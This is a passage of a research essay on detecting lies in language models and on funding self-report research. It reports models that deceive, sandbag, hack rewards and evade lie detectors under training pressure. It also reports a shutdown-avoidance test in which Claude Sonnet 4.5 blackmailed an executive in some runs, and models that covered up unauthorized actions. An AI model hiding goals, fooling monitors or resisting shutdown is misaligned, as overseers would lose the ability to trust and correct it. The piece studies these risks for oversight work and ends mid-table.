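The detection rate *d* could rise with scale even as models get better at concealment, because more capable models may also reveal more through their reasoning, activations and answers to follow-up questions.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute provide the broadest evidence. In June 2026 they compared four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and then on the 13 models they had trained to lie.

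### Four ways to catch a lie

Suppose a model has just answered "No" to the tester's question about a hidden goal.

The tester could give the transcript to another language model acting as a judge. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro. The judge sees the suspect's chain of thought and answer, but not the system prompt, which may contain an instruction to lie. It rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the suspect is lying, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection. This method works best when the suspect writes down something incriminating.

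A probe uses a model's activations to detect false reports. The Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, is trained on a model's activations as it processes factual statements under instructions either to be honest or to deceive. The probe finds a pattern at one layer that separates the two conditions, then scores a new answer by averaging over the answer's words.

For the "Did you lie?" probe, researchers ask the model whether its last message was a lie, and the probe reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no". In the training examples, some models lie and then confess, while others lie and then deny it, so the probe can't rely on the answer itself and has to detect something the lying models have in common.

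The last detector uses 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. For each question, it records how much more probable "yes" is than "no", and a classifier checks these values for the pattern that tends to follow a lie. This method requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of the three trained detectors so that each would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

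### Lies that a prompt asks for

To compare models, Cooney and colleagues built a set of trivia questions called Varied Deception. Each question comes with one prompt that encourages honesty and one that encourages lying, for instance through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to stand by its lie if challenged, which makes the test harder for detectors that rely on follow-up questions.

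All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The Spearman correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's score on a capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The table compares median balanced accuracy for the nine models with the lowest index scores and the eleven with the highest. The last column gives the result for the model organisms.

| Detector | Least capable models, prompted lies | Most capable models, prompted lies | Organisms trained to lie |
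|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The trend is less consistent within model families. Among the Gemma 4 models, the Apollo probe's accuracy rises from 0.79 on the smallest to 0.95 on the 31B model, but the "Did you lie?" probe's accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.68. The "Did you lie?" probe also did worse on Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, than on Qwen3.5 4B (0.73 versus 0.82).

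Part of the judge's improvement comes from newer models writing out their reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which answer without a chain of thought, the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60, so it probably couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. On every other model it scored at least 0.74, and usually more than 0.9. Training a model to reason in writing can therefore affect this detector's score more than the model's size does.

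Reported detection rates also depend on how researchers set the threshold. Earlier work reported that the Apollo probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test, with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the test, they found that the released code calculated the threshold differently from the published description. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

### Lies that come from training

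Cooney and colleagues made their model organisms by prompting a model to follow a secret behaviour, having GPT-5.5 make small corrections to its replies, and fine-tuning the model on those replies with the prompt removed. One organism does badly on maths questions, but only in English. Another invents academic citations when answering questions about AI safety.

The researchers then asked each organism about its secret, along with control questions in the same format that it had no reason to lie about. For example, they also asked the organism that hides its belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's hair colour.

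For the three detectors that do not read reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the organisms. The judge, which does read reasoning, still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training replies whose reasoning clearly stated the hidden belief. This selected for organisms that state the belief in their reasoning.

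The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers. Much of its failure came from its threshold, which was set on ordinary requests and did not suit answers to questions about secrets. A tester could set a better threshold using examples of the model's honest answers to similar questions, but when the model has a real hidden goal, the tester doesn't know which answers are honest.

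A follow-up experiment helps to explain the drop. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen3.5 27B the system prompt for the gender secret, so it told the same lies without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still performed at about chance. They had learned to detect false answers to factual questions, but not a model denying something it knew. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these prompted denials, so its lower score on the organisms probably comes from the fine-tuning.

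For two of the detectors, the important difference was whether the model was lying about trivia or about its own knowledge. Steady improvement in detecting prompted lies about trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model's denial of a hidden goal would also become easier to catch.

### Proving that the model believes otherwise

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they know the model is lying, which requires knowing what it believes. But Cooney and colleagues point out that establishing what a model believes when it says the opposite is already a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method can expose, and they leave out the most worrying lies, which no method can expose. This probably makes detectors look better than they are.

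A model's chain of thought can be evidence that it holds a belief, but a model trained on written reasoning might reproduce the words without holding the belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested whether the organisms acted on their beliefs in unfamiliar situations. Gender organisms built on Qwen3.5 assumed the gender that matched their training in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen3.6 did so in 78%. An earlier organism, meant to believe the user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including puzzles disguised as a hedge-fund interview. Even a perfectly consistent organism would not reach 100%, because many of the questions can be answered without the hidden belief.

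Asking the model under friendlier conditions is another way to find out what it believes, but that works only if its self-reports are reliable. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about objectives and training to an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four of them. It said that it had a hidden objective, a goal not meant for users to know, and a hidden goal related to how it was evaluated, and that it aimed to do whatever reward models (the systems that score answers during training) rated highly. But it said no when asked whether it had a *secret* objective.

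When asked the same questions, a version of Llama that did have a hidden objective, to exploit the biases of reward models, also said that it had a hidden objective and a goal not meant for users. Because both models gave the same answers, these confessions didn't help distinguish them. The modified model also denied exploiting reward models in response to most direct questions about it, but falsely confessed to a plan to take over the world.

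Some language models rarely confess falsely. Llama 3.1 8B gave false confessions on six of eleven questions about deliberate underperformance and Llama 3.3 70B on three, while Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models gave none. On questions about four traits used in AuditBench, Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to a trait 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 2.5% or less for two recent Qwen models. The larger Llama made fewer false confessions than the smaller one, but the differences between model families were greater.

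### When the lie and the truth are the same sentence

An honest model and a lying one would both answer "No" to the tester's question, so a useful detector must distinguish between identical answers. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *The Geometry of Lies*, using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. One of its seven datasets contains false self-reports about knowledge, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although other tests have established that it does.

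A judge reading the transcript is the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall, but it cannot catch these denials because nothing in the text shows what the model knows. One standard probe, applied to Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than lies. A rule that flags every denial of knowledge scores 0.916 without examining the model, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset are denials. A detector could therefore get an excellent score just by recognising how these replies are worded.

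To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies in which Llama wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Detectors built from a model playing honest and deceptive characters had worked fairly well on other datasets, but on these replies they did no better than random directions in Llama's activations.

They then built a detector for whether the model knows the answer to a question. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each one. The average difference in activations between the two groups gave them a direction that should track this knowledge. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. When the researchers set thresholds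 that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they evaluated this way caught half of the lies on any model.

Building the same kind of detector for goals would be harder. A researcher can choose questions that a model can answer and questions that it cannot, but finding a comparable direction for goals would require pairs of models with and without a hidden goal. Model organisms could provide these pairs, though the detector might learn the traces of a particular training method.

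Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes a more general sign of lying, which is that a model that knows the truth and says something else has to represent both. He measures how much of a model's internal activity remains after removing its strongest patterns:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

Nyoma trained a GPT-2 model to know the truth but lie on cue. Its residual rank was at least twice that of a model trained to give the same wrong answers without ever learning the right ones. In newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a lie always had a higher residual rank than an honest answer to the same question. Telling two of the models to hide their deception did not make it harder to detect.

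The perfect scores come mainly from comparing two answers when one is already known to be a lie, but a tester has only a single "No" to judge. Elaborate prompts might also produce a higher residual rank than plain questions. The gap remained when Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts with filler words, but filler does not make a plain question resemble a request to play a liar. He also found that uncertainty raised the measure in the smallest of the newer models. The ratio between lies and honest answers on this measure was 1.41 for both the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, so that comparison gives no sign that larger models are easier to catch.

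Many probes seem to rely on superficial cues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes, including the "Did you lie?" probe, on models playing characters with false beliefs, and reported failures on role-play and spurious correlations. More hopefully, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception the model doesn't put into words. One of its probes combines activations from many layers and words instead of reading a single point in the network, an approach Cooney and colleagues also recommend.

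Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) invited teams to build detectors for models that had been made to lie in different ways. EleutherAI, one of 19 teams, tried hundreds of variants on more than 30 datasets. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner of the final track for detectors with access to a model's internals scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. That judgement is again a kind of self-report. The method may work well on models told to lie, but a model protecting its own goal would also have a reason to judge the transcript falsely.

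### Reading what a model is ready to say

Most probes need examples of lies to learn from. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a tool that does not, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a set of activations would make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, and average this over a thousand texts:

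*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying the current activations by *J* and then applying the model's usual step for turning the final layer into words produces a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts helps pick out ideas the model could express if the occasion arose, even when it is about to say something else.

These representations make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations but has a large influence on what models report. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category, then replaced only the workspace part of that item's representation with that of another item. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation instead. Suppressing the workspace also badly damaged reasoning that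 requires several silent steps but left simple classification intact.

If this account is right, it is good news for detecting strategic lies. Strategic lying requires access, and the information a model can report seems to pass through the same place as its deliberate reasoning. A goal that a model can knowingly hide might then be one that the lens can read. (Attribution similarity, by contrast, can show that a report draws on a preference without showing what the preference is.)

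Two model organisms support this idea. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a model without the hidden objective. The other had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" when the model received an ordinary request for code. In both cases the researchers knew what to look for, whereas a tester who did not know the goal would have to notice the relevant words in a long list.

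The lens also showed evaluation awareness affecting behaviour. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its workspace. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed those words' directions from its activations.

As in Lindsey's tests of thought control, suppression was incomplete. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared near the top of the lens's list. However, they do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, because well-practised behaviour can bypass the workspace and the lens can only identify concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know how the workspace changes with model size. In their experiments,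 larger models tended to be better at holding a requested idea in the workspace, which weakly suggests that their deliberate plans might be easier to read.

The same research led to counterfactual reflection training, a method for making models more honest. The researchers interrupt a task, ask the model to reflect on it, and train the model to give an answer based on ethical principles. They train only on the reflection, not on the task. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved more honestly in tasks that were not interrupted. On a scale from 0 to 1, its dishonesty score when reporting on a software bug that an agent had fabricated fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and its score for following hidden instructions to deceive users fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

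After the training, the lens showed more words such as "honest" and "ethical". Removing the directions for these and related words raised the dishonesty score on the fabricated bug back to 0.22, so much of the improvement there depended on them. On the deception test, removing them undid only part of the improvement. The lens is therefore more useful as a check than it would be if the words had no effect on the model's behavior. The method mainly reduces the misreporting rate *m*, and the experiments do not show whether it would work on a model with a goal of its own to protect.

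### Putting a lie detector into training

A developer with a good lie detector will be tempted to use it in training, which could teach the model either to stop lying or to lie in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when each happens.

One paper imagines a company with cheap reviewers who prefer a pleasant lie to the truth and expensive reviewers who can recognise lies. A probe on the model's activations determines which answers go to the expensive reviewers. The reward is 1 for an honest answer, −1 for a lie that the probe detects, and 2 for a lie that it misses. The model therefore earns the most by lying without being caught. The training data consist of about 65,000 paired answers. In one example, a chief financial officer asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the model can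 either disclose or deny that it recommended unsuitable content to children.

Whether training produced honest models or models that evaded the detector depended on how many lies the detector caught, how far training let the model move from its original behaviour, and how much the model could explore. When models learned from rewards for their own answers, some ended up deceiving in more than 85% of cases while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When models learned only from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. There was no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

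*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and found less undetected deception in larger models. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected after training fell from 34% for the 1B model to 14% for the 405B model. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier decline. The trend was reliable only for detectors that caught most lies (at least 80% for Llama).

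Better detection only partly explains why larger models were more honest after training. The probes tended to improve with model size, but their AUROC was above 0.98 at every size. Larger models were also less deceptive before the final stage of training, which kept them more honest afterwards. When detectors missed more lies, however, larger reward models were better at learning that undetected lies are rewarded. The result could therefore reverse if a larger model started out less honest or a detector became less accurate.

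Accuracy also depended on the training examples. Detectors trained on MASK transferred reasonably well to Llama's answers, but to catch 90% of Qwen's lies, they also flagged more than 30% of its truthful answers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on other models' answers and used it on answers from Llama 8B itself, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the strictest settings.

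The experiments put pressure on models to beat the detector, unlike the comparison across 31 models. But the lies contradict facts visible in the prompt, and none of the models reasons in writing before it answers. A developer training a model to be honest when it denies having hidden goals would have no document to check the answer against.

### The trend in the detection rate

When someone prompts a model to lie about facts, or rewards it for doing so, *d* probably rises with the model's capability. This result holds for four kinds of detector on 31 models, and the training experiments suggest the same trend up to 405 billion parameters. Larger models' activations seem to represent the difference between truth and falsehood more clearly, which gives a probe a stronger signal.

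There is no comparable evidence of a trend for lies that models have learned in order to protect a secret. All 13 organisms come from two closely related models of the same size, so they show that these lies are harder to detect, but not how detection changes with scale. Nobody trained the organisms to defeat the detectors. Cooney and colleagues also suggest that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and lie clumsily during it, saving its better lies for later.

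The judge that reads a model's reasoning currently has the best record of detecting false reports, but it is also the method least certain to keep working as models scale. It benefited when models began to reason in writing, yet GPT-6 Astra already includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did. Tools that read activations do not depend on what a model writes, though they still have trouble with self-reports.

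Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detection. The weak hope is that a detector can provide some useful evidence as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. They think this remains plausible. The strong hope is that a detector can support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal". They consider this well out of reach.

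Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden goal, and would certainly know about the goal and deny it if it had one. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the study, the best detector that doesn't use the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. If it were right 91% of the time about both liars and honest models, a model whose denial passed the check would still have a 9% chance of having a hidden goal. On the organisms, the best such detector had a balanced accuracy of only 0.65, which under the same assumption would leave a 35% chance.

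In the toy calculation, where *d* adds *amd* to the warning rate, the result depends heavily on the type of lie. The model with good access lies nine times out of ten, and the calculation assumes a 10% prior chance of a hidden goal and a 5% false alarm rate. If the check has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which is typical for prompted lies, a denial that passes it lowers the chance of a hidden goal to 3.4%. With 0.65, the chance falls only to 6.8%, and with the Apollo probe's 0.52 it falls only to 8.9%, which is hardly better than not checking.

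## What the two trends imply for the long-run value of self-report research

Anyone deciding whether to fund research on self-reports has to guess how useful those reports will be in future models. The measurements so far are consistent with the research proving very valuable or almost worthless.

### Two paths with the same access

In an invented example, a model's access rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 over three generations. Nobody checks the answers, so *d* is zero and the warning rate *s* is *a*(1 − *m*). Misreporting grows slowly on one path and fast on the other. As before, one model in ten has a hidden goal, and there are no false alarms.

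| Generation | *a* | Slow path: *m* | *s* | Hidden goal after a denial | Fast path: *m* | *s* | Hidden goal after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 7.2% | 0 | 0.30 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 5.5% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 4.9% | 0.95 | 0.045 | 9.6% |

A researcher who measured only access would see the same steady progress on both paths. On the fast path, though, a denial from the third generation barely changes the tester's initial 10% estimate that the model has a hidden goal. If 5% of innocent models also set off warnings, that denial would be very slight evidence *for* a hidden goal.

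Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) describes how something like a jump in *m* from 0 to 0.95 could happen, extreme as it looks. Larger models might better understand how their training is graded, so gaming the grader would work in more training tasks. If success in one task also made a model more likely to try gaming in others, the effect would compound. Apollo offers this as a toy model, not a prediction, and it concerns behaviour under oversight in general, which would include false self-reports.

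The best timing for research depends on the path. On the fast path, the first generation accounts for just over half of the total warning rate across all three generations (0.30 out of 0.585). On the slow path, it accounts for less than a quarter. If the fast path holds, a project that takes a whole generation to produce a usable method would therefore miss half of the benefit. A funder who fears that path should prefer quick, cheap projects on present models to long ones.

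However, a warning is worth more when the model is more dangerous. If the harm a hidden goal could do triples with each generation, the fast path's warnings are worth 0.30, 0.72 and about 0.41 in first-generation units, so they are most valuable in the second generation. They are most valuable in the first generation only if the potential harm grows by less than 25% each time. On the fast path, then, self-reports are most informative at the start and most valuable either then or soon after.

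Early self-reports may also help researchers develop lie detectors for later models. Setting a detector's threshold well requires honest answers to questions about secrets, and models that still answer honestly could supply many of them. The questions and procedures would carry over to later models, but the detectors would not, since Cooney and colleagues trained a new one for each model they tested.

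### Four cases and what to fund in each

Introspective access could also stop improving. The next table starts from roughly the first generation above and shows four possible outcomes for later models, with and without checks that catch half of all lies.

| Access | Misreporting | *s* without checks | *s* with checks | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves to 0.9 | Rare (0.1) | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.045 |
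| Improves to 0.9 | Common (0.9) | 0.09 | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| Stalls at 0.3 | Rare (0.1) | 0.27 | 0.285 | 0.015 |
| Stalls at 0.3 | Common (0.9) | 0.03 | 0.165 | 0.135 |

If access improves and misreporting stays rare, asking a model about itself becomes the cheapest audit available and one of the best. Research on self-reports would then be useful now and much more useful later, and the main other priority for funding would be work that keeps *m* low. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism about that work. In the study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about half an hour. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the best one against deception still worked on a model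 4.5 times larger than the one it was developed on. However, that is a modest increase in size, and the target was a public benchmark that tests for lies about facts.

Some verification would still be necessary in this case, because a drop in confessions from one model generation to the next could mean either fewer hidden goals or more lying.

If access improves but misreporting becomes common, the model has the information and withholds it. Checking self-reports adds more here than in any of the other cases, so most of the funding should go to ways of getting the information without the model's cooperation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers one candidate. The method trains two copies of a model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that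 description. The reward depends on the accuracy of the reconstruction, so a description earns nothing extra for flattering the model. The training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be faithful, but in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

Self-report research would still have a role in that scenario, though a smaller one. For instance, experiments that locate where a model stores a preference it can report also help interpretability researchers know where to look.

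If introspective access stops improving and strategic misreporting stays rare, models will seldom lie about their internal states but will mostly be unable to report them accurately. A better lie detector would be nearly worthless because there would be few lies to detect, and self-report research would keep roughly the value it has today. It would be more useful to work on raising access directly, for example by controlling which layers change in training, and on behavioural tests that don't involve asking models about themselves.

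If models' introspective access stops improving and misreporting becomes common, unchecked reports will be worth almost nothing, and even good lie detection will recover only part of what an honest model with poor access would have told the tester. Behavioural audits and direct searches for goals should then take nearly all of the budget. Cooney and colleagues suspect that general red-teaming, in which one team builds misbehaving models and another tries to expose them, may be a better investment than improvements that help only lie detectors, because stronger model organisms would help many auditing methods.

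A model can fall under different cases depending on what the tester asks about. It might have accurate information about its planned goals and deliberately misreport them, but have no information about how often it gives in to users.

### Training a better witness

The most developed argument for investing in self-reports comes from Perez and Long's *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), which predates all of these experiments. Perez and Long wanted to know whether AI systems have experiences or desires that would matter morally. They considered models' statements about this at the time worthless as evidence, since a model can say "I am in pain" because it is imitating human text or because raters rewarded such statements.

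One proposal is to train a model on many questions about itself that researchers can already answer, such as whether it wrote a given passage, which tools it can use, or whether it can answer a particular question. Researchers leave whole categories of questions out of the training. If the model also answers those correctly, researchers have some reason to trust its answers to questions that nobody can check.

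Perez and Long propose separating introspection from general knowledge by training a control model on matched questions that don't concern the model itself. For example, the main model learns to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", while the control learns what the average accuracy is in general. If the main model claims some inner state more often than the control does, the difference is an estimate of how much introspection contributed. They would also filter out or label training text about machine consciousness, avoid rewarding any particular answer about the model's inner states, and compare many variants of a model, since two models that differ only in the order of their training examples should not give opposite reports.

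The proposal would raise *a* more surely than it would lower *m*. A model usually has nothing to gain from lying about which tools it can use, so accurate answers to such questions are weak evidence that it will be honest when it could gain from lying. Perez and Long discuss strategic misreporting, call the concern speculative, and suggest two remedies. One is to give the model a strong general habit of telling the truth. Self-report fine-tuning trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors, and the model then also admitted secret objectives, which is evidence that such a habit can spread. The other remedy is to use models that only predict text and do not pursue long-term goals. That advice is less useful now because developers train their leading models as agents on longer and longer tasks.

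They also worry that the training could change what it is meant to measure. If training rewards a model both for being truthful and for saying that it has no preferences, the model can satisfy both demands only by having no preferences. This would spoil an experiment on moral status. A tester worried about hidden goals would welcome it, provided that the reward for truthfulness really tracks the truth. If it doesn't, the training just rewards the model for denying that it has preferences.

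Perez and Long say they are not confident that the approach can work. Long now directs Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems and is similarly cautious. Parker (2026) reports in *Not a Self-Report* that Eleos titled its account of interviewing Claude Opus 4 "Why Model Self-Reports Are Insufficient — and Why We Studied Them Anyway". *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* summarises two of Long's reasons for asking anyway: models' testimony may become more meaningful as they become more capable, and asking sets an ethical precedent in case a model is ever conscious. The second reason would hold even on the fast path. An NYU page (2025) notes that Anthropic and Eleos both warned against taking the interview evidence at face value.

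Repeated interviews do let researchers check whether a model's account holds steady, one of the comparisons that Perez and Long recommend. Eleos found Claude Mythos Preview much less suggestible than Opus 4 on questions about its welfare, according to *Eleos AI Research*, a summary of the assessment. A steadier account is easier to study. It could come from better self-knowledge, but a well-rehearsed answer from post-training would look just as steady. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 described its own reports as unreliable 97% of the time, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 5*. The description may well be true, but because the model gives it almost every time, it doesn't help testers decide which reports to believe.

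Sceptics would say that all this assumes an ability models may lack, for the reasons that Shiller and Song and colleagues gave. Two studies from Caltech and its partners add reasons to expect introspective access to stop improving for at least some topics. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared 11 frontier models' self-reports with their behaviour in four tasks. Answers to questions about a specific intended action predicted behaviour as well as they do in people, as long as the question and task were in the same conversation. When they were in separate conversations, the answers predicted only behaviour that did not depend much on the immediate prompt. Giving the models a fixed persona made their self-reports more stable but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

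Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, shifted the internal activations of four open models. They applied each shift in the same direction and by the same amount while a model filled in a questionnaire about risk and while it took risks in a task. The directions that changed its answers were largely separate from those that changed its behaviour. If that held generally, a larger model could become more articulate about itself without its reports drawing any more on what drives its behaviour.

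The sceptics have a strong case against treating present scores as a trend in introspective access. Their case is weaker as a forecast, because the 32-billion-parameter model that learned to report its random preferences had no outside source for them. Even if the sceptics are right, self-report research is useful because it took these experiments to show that access was missing, and testers who know this will stop relying on models' denials.

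### Which reports a model has reason to falsify

The four cases depend on what the model is reporting about, because *m* applies only where a model has a motive to misreport. If a model on the fast path has no reason to misstate how unsure it is of an answer, the warning rate for reports of uncertainty equals *a*, which rises from 0.30 to 0.90 over three generations. Over the same generations, the warning rate for hidden goals falls to 0.045. A developer could rationally expand work on reports of uncertainty while giving up on reports of hidden goals.

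Removing a model's motive to misreport does not improve its introspective access, so its self-reports may still be inaccurate. The models that Variengien tested misjudged their own abilities with no obvious reason to misreport them.

Training can also supply a motive where none existed. Mistakes are the clearest example. Say that an agent which admits a mistake loses *c* of its reward, while one that hides it loses *k* if a checker catches it, which happens with probability *d*. On average, hiding pays better whenever

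*dk* < *c*

If the penalty for admitting a mistake is the same as the penalty for being caught hiding it, hiding is the better strategy unless the checker catches every hidden mistake. If the penalty for being caught is twice as large, the checker has to catch at least half of them to make admitting no worse than hiding. Apollo Research argues that the pressure to hide mistakes grows with capability, because the gap widens between what models can do and what people can verify, and that oversight of a model's reasoning has the same problem as oversight of its results. A developer can avoid the need for a minimum detection rate by removing the penalty for admitting mistakes, which is the idea behind OpenAI's separately rewarded confessions.

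This kind of training rewards any answer that omits the mistake, whether or not the model knows about it, so the model need not be lying at first. But once a model can recognise its mistakes, the same reward favours knowingly omitting them, so better introspective access could turn an oversight into concealment.

Reports about welfare raise a different problem, because the motive to misreport could point in either direction. Perez and Long imagine a model that says it will feel sad unless the user helps it with a search. They note that such claims would be tempting to use because people often react strongly to them and can neither confirm nor refute them. A developer, however, may prefer a model that denies having feelings. Rodriguez quotes Long as unwilling to dismiss models' welfare claims but still wondering, "Do you really, though?" Researchers can't install a hidden welfare trait and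 later check reports against it, so they can't measure either *a* or *d* directly. Funding decisions about welfare reports have to rest on how the same models perform on subjects where the truth is known.

### What laboratories and institutes are prioritising

Most recent statements of research priorities favour checking models over asking them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work that should produce benefits immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. He considers this work pressing because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and because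 Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These priorities go some way towards the checking of self-reports that he forecast in 2025.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) set aside ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and to judge their progress by experiment.

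The research organisation Transluce wants to question a separate model about the one being studied. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an overseer on a large collection of experiments performed on a "subject" model and rewarding it for solving oversight tasks with verifiable answers. People could then ask the overseer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the subject has an objective it would not admit to. The overseer need not share the subject's motive to hide the answer, but it would lack any privileged access the subject has to its own states, and the tester would have to establish that the overseer itself is reliable.

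In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research moves tests of current models to second place, arguing that they cannot show what the next generation will do. Its first priority is now to learn how trends such as longer training tasks and greater situational awareness affect misalignment. Apollo had argued in January that this work should start immediately, while models already show signs of gaming their oversight and still reveal much of their reasoning in writing.

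Li, by contrast, expects that training models to explain themselves will become practical with scale, and she values it for more than detecting secrets. Training a model to act consistently with short explanations of itself might make it more predictable and let users steer it by telling it what to change. These benefits could remain even if the model were somewhat dishonest about its goals, as long as it did not falsify the explanations people rely on.

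The laboratories could be spending this way without expecting the fast path. Verification also makes sense for someone who does not know which path they are on, and for a company that has to investigate an incident this month.

### When measuring the trends is worth the cost

Suppose a funder can back either self-report work, which is worth 10 on the slow path and 2 on the fast one, or verification work, which is worth 7 on both. If the paths are equally likely, self-report work has an expected value of 6, so the funder chooses verification.

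Now suppose the funder can learn which path is real before choosing. They back self-reports on the slow path and get 10, and back verification on the fast path and get 7. The average is 8.5, so the information is worth up to 1.5.

Real measurements would sometimes point to the wrong path. If a measurement is right with probability *r* on either path, a funder who follows it can expect

4.5 + 4*r*

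This exceeds 7 only when *r* is above 0.625. A measurement that is right 75% of the time is worth 0.5, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the funder should ignore it and back verification anyway. The value also depends on prior opinion, since someone already 90% sure of the slow path would back self-reports and gain only 0.5 from knowing the answer for certain.

The example's least realistic assumption is that verification has the same payoff, 7, on both paths. In the third generation, checks that catch half of all lies add 0.43 to the warning rate on the fast path and 0.18 on the slow one. If verification instead had a payoff of 9 on the fast path and 5 on the slow one, it would still average 7, but knowing the path would raise the expected payoff to 9.5. Knowing the path is more valuable when each programme's value depends more on it. The two programmes also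 help each other, so a real funder would split the money between them and use the information to adjust the proportions.

### The experiment that would measure all three rates

Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to make this choice. The existing measurements of *a*, *m* and *d* come from different models and different kinds of secret, so they cannot go into one formula.

A joint experiment would start with one open family of models at four or more sizes, all with the same post-training. At each size, researchers would train many copies to have a random preference that the training data never states, and leave other copies without one. They would then question every copy twice, once with a reason to hide something and once without.

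| | No motive to hide | Motive to hide |
|---|---|---|
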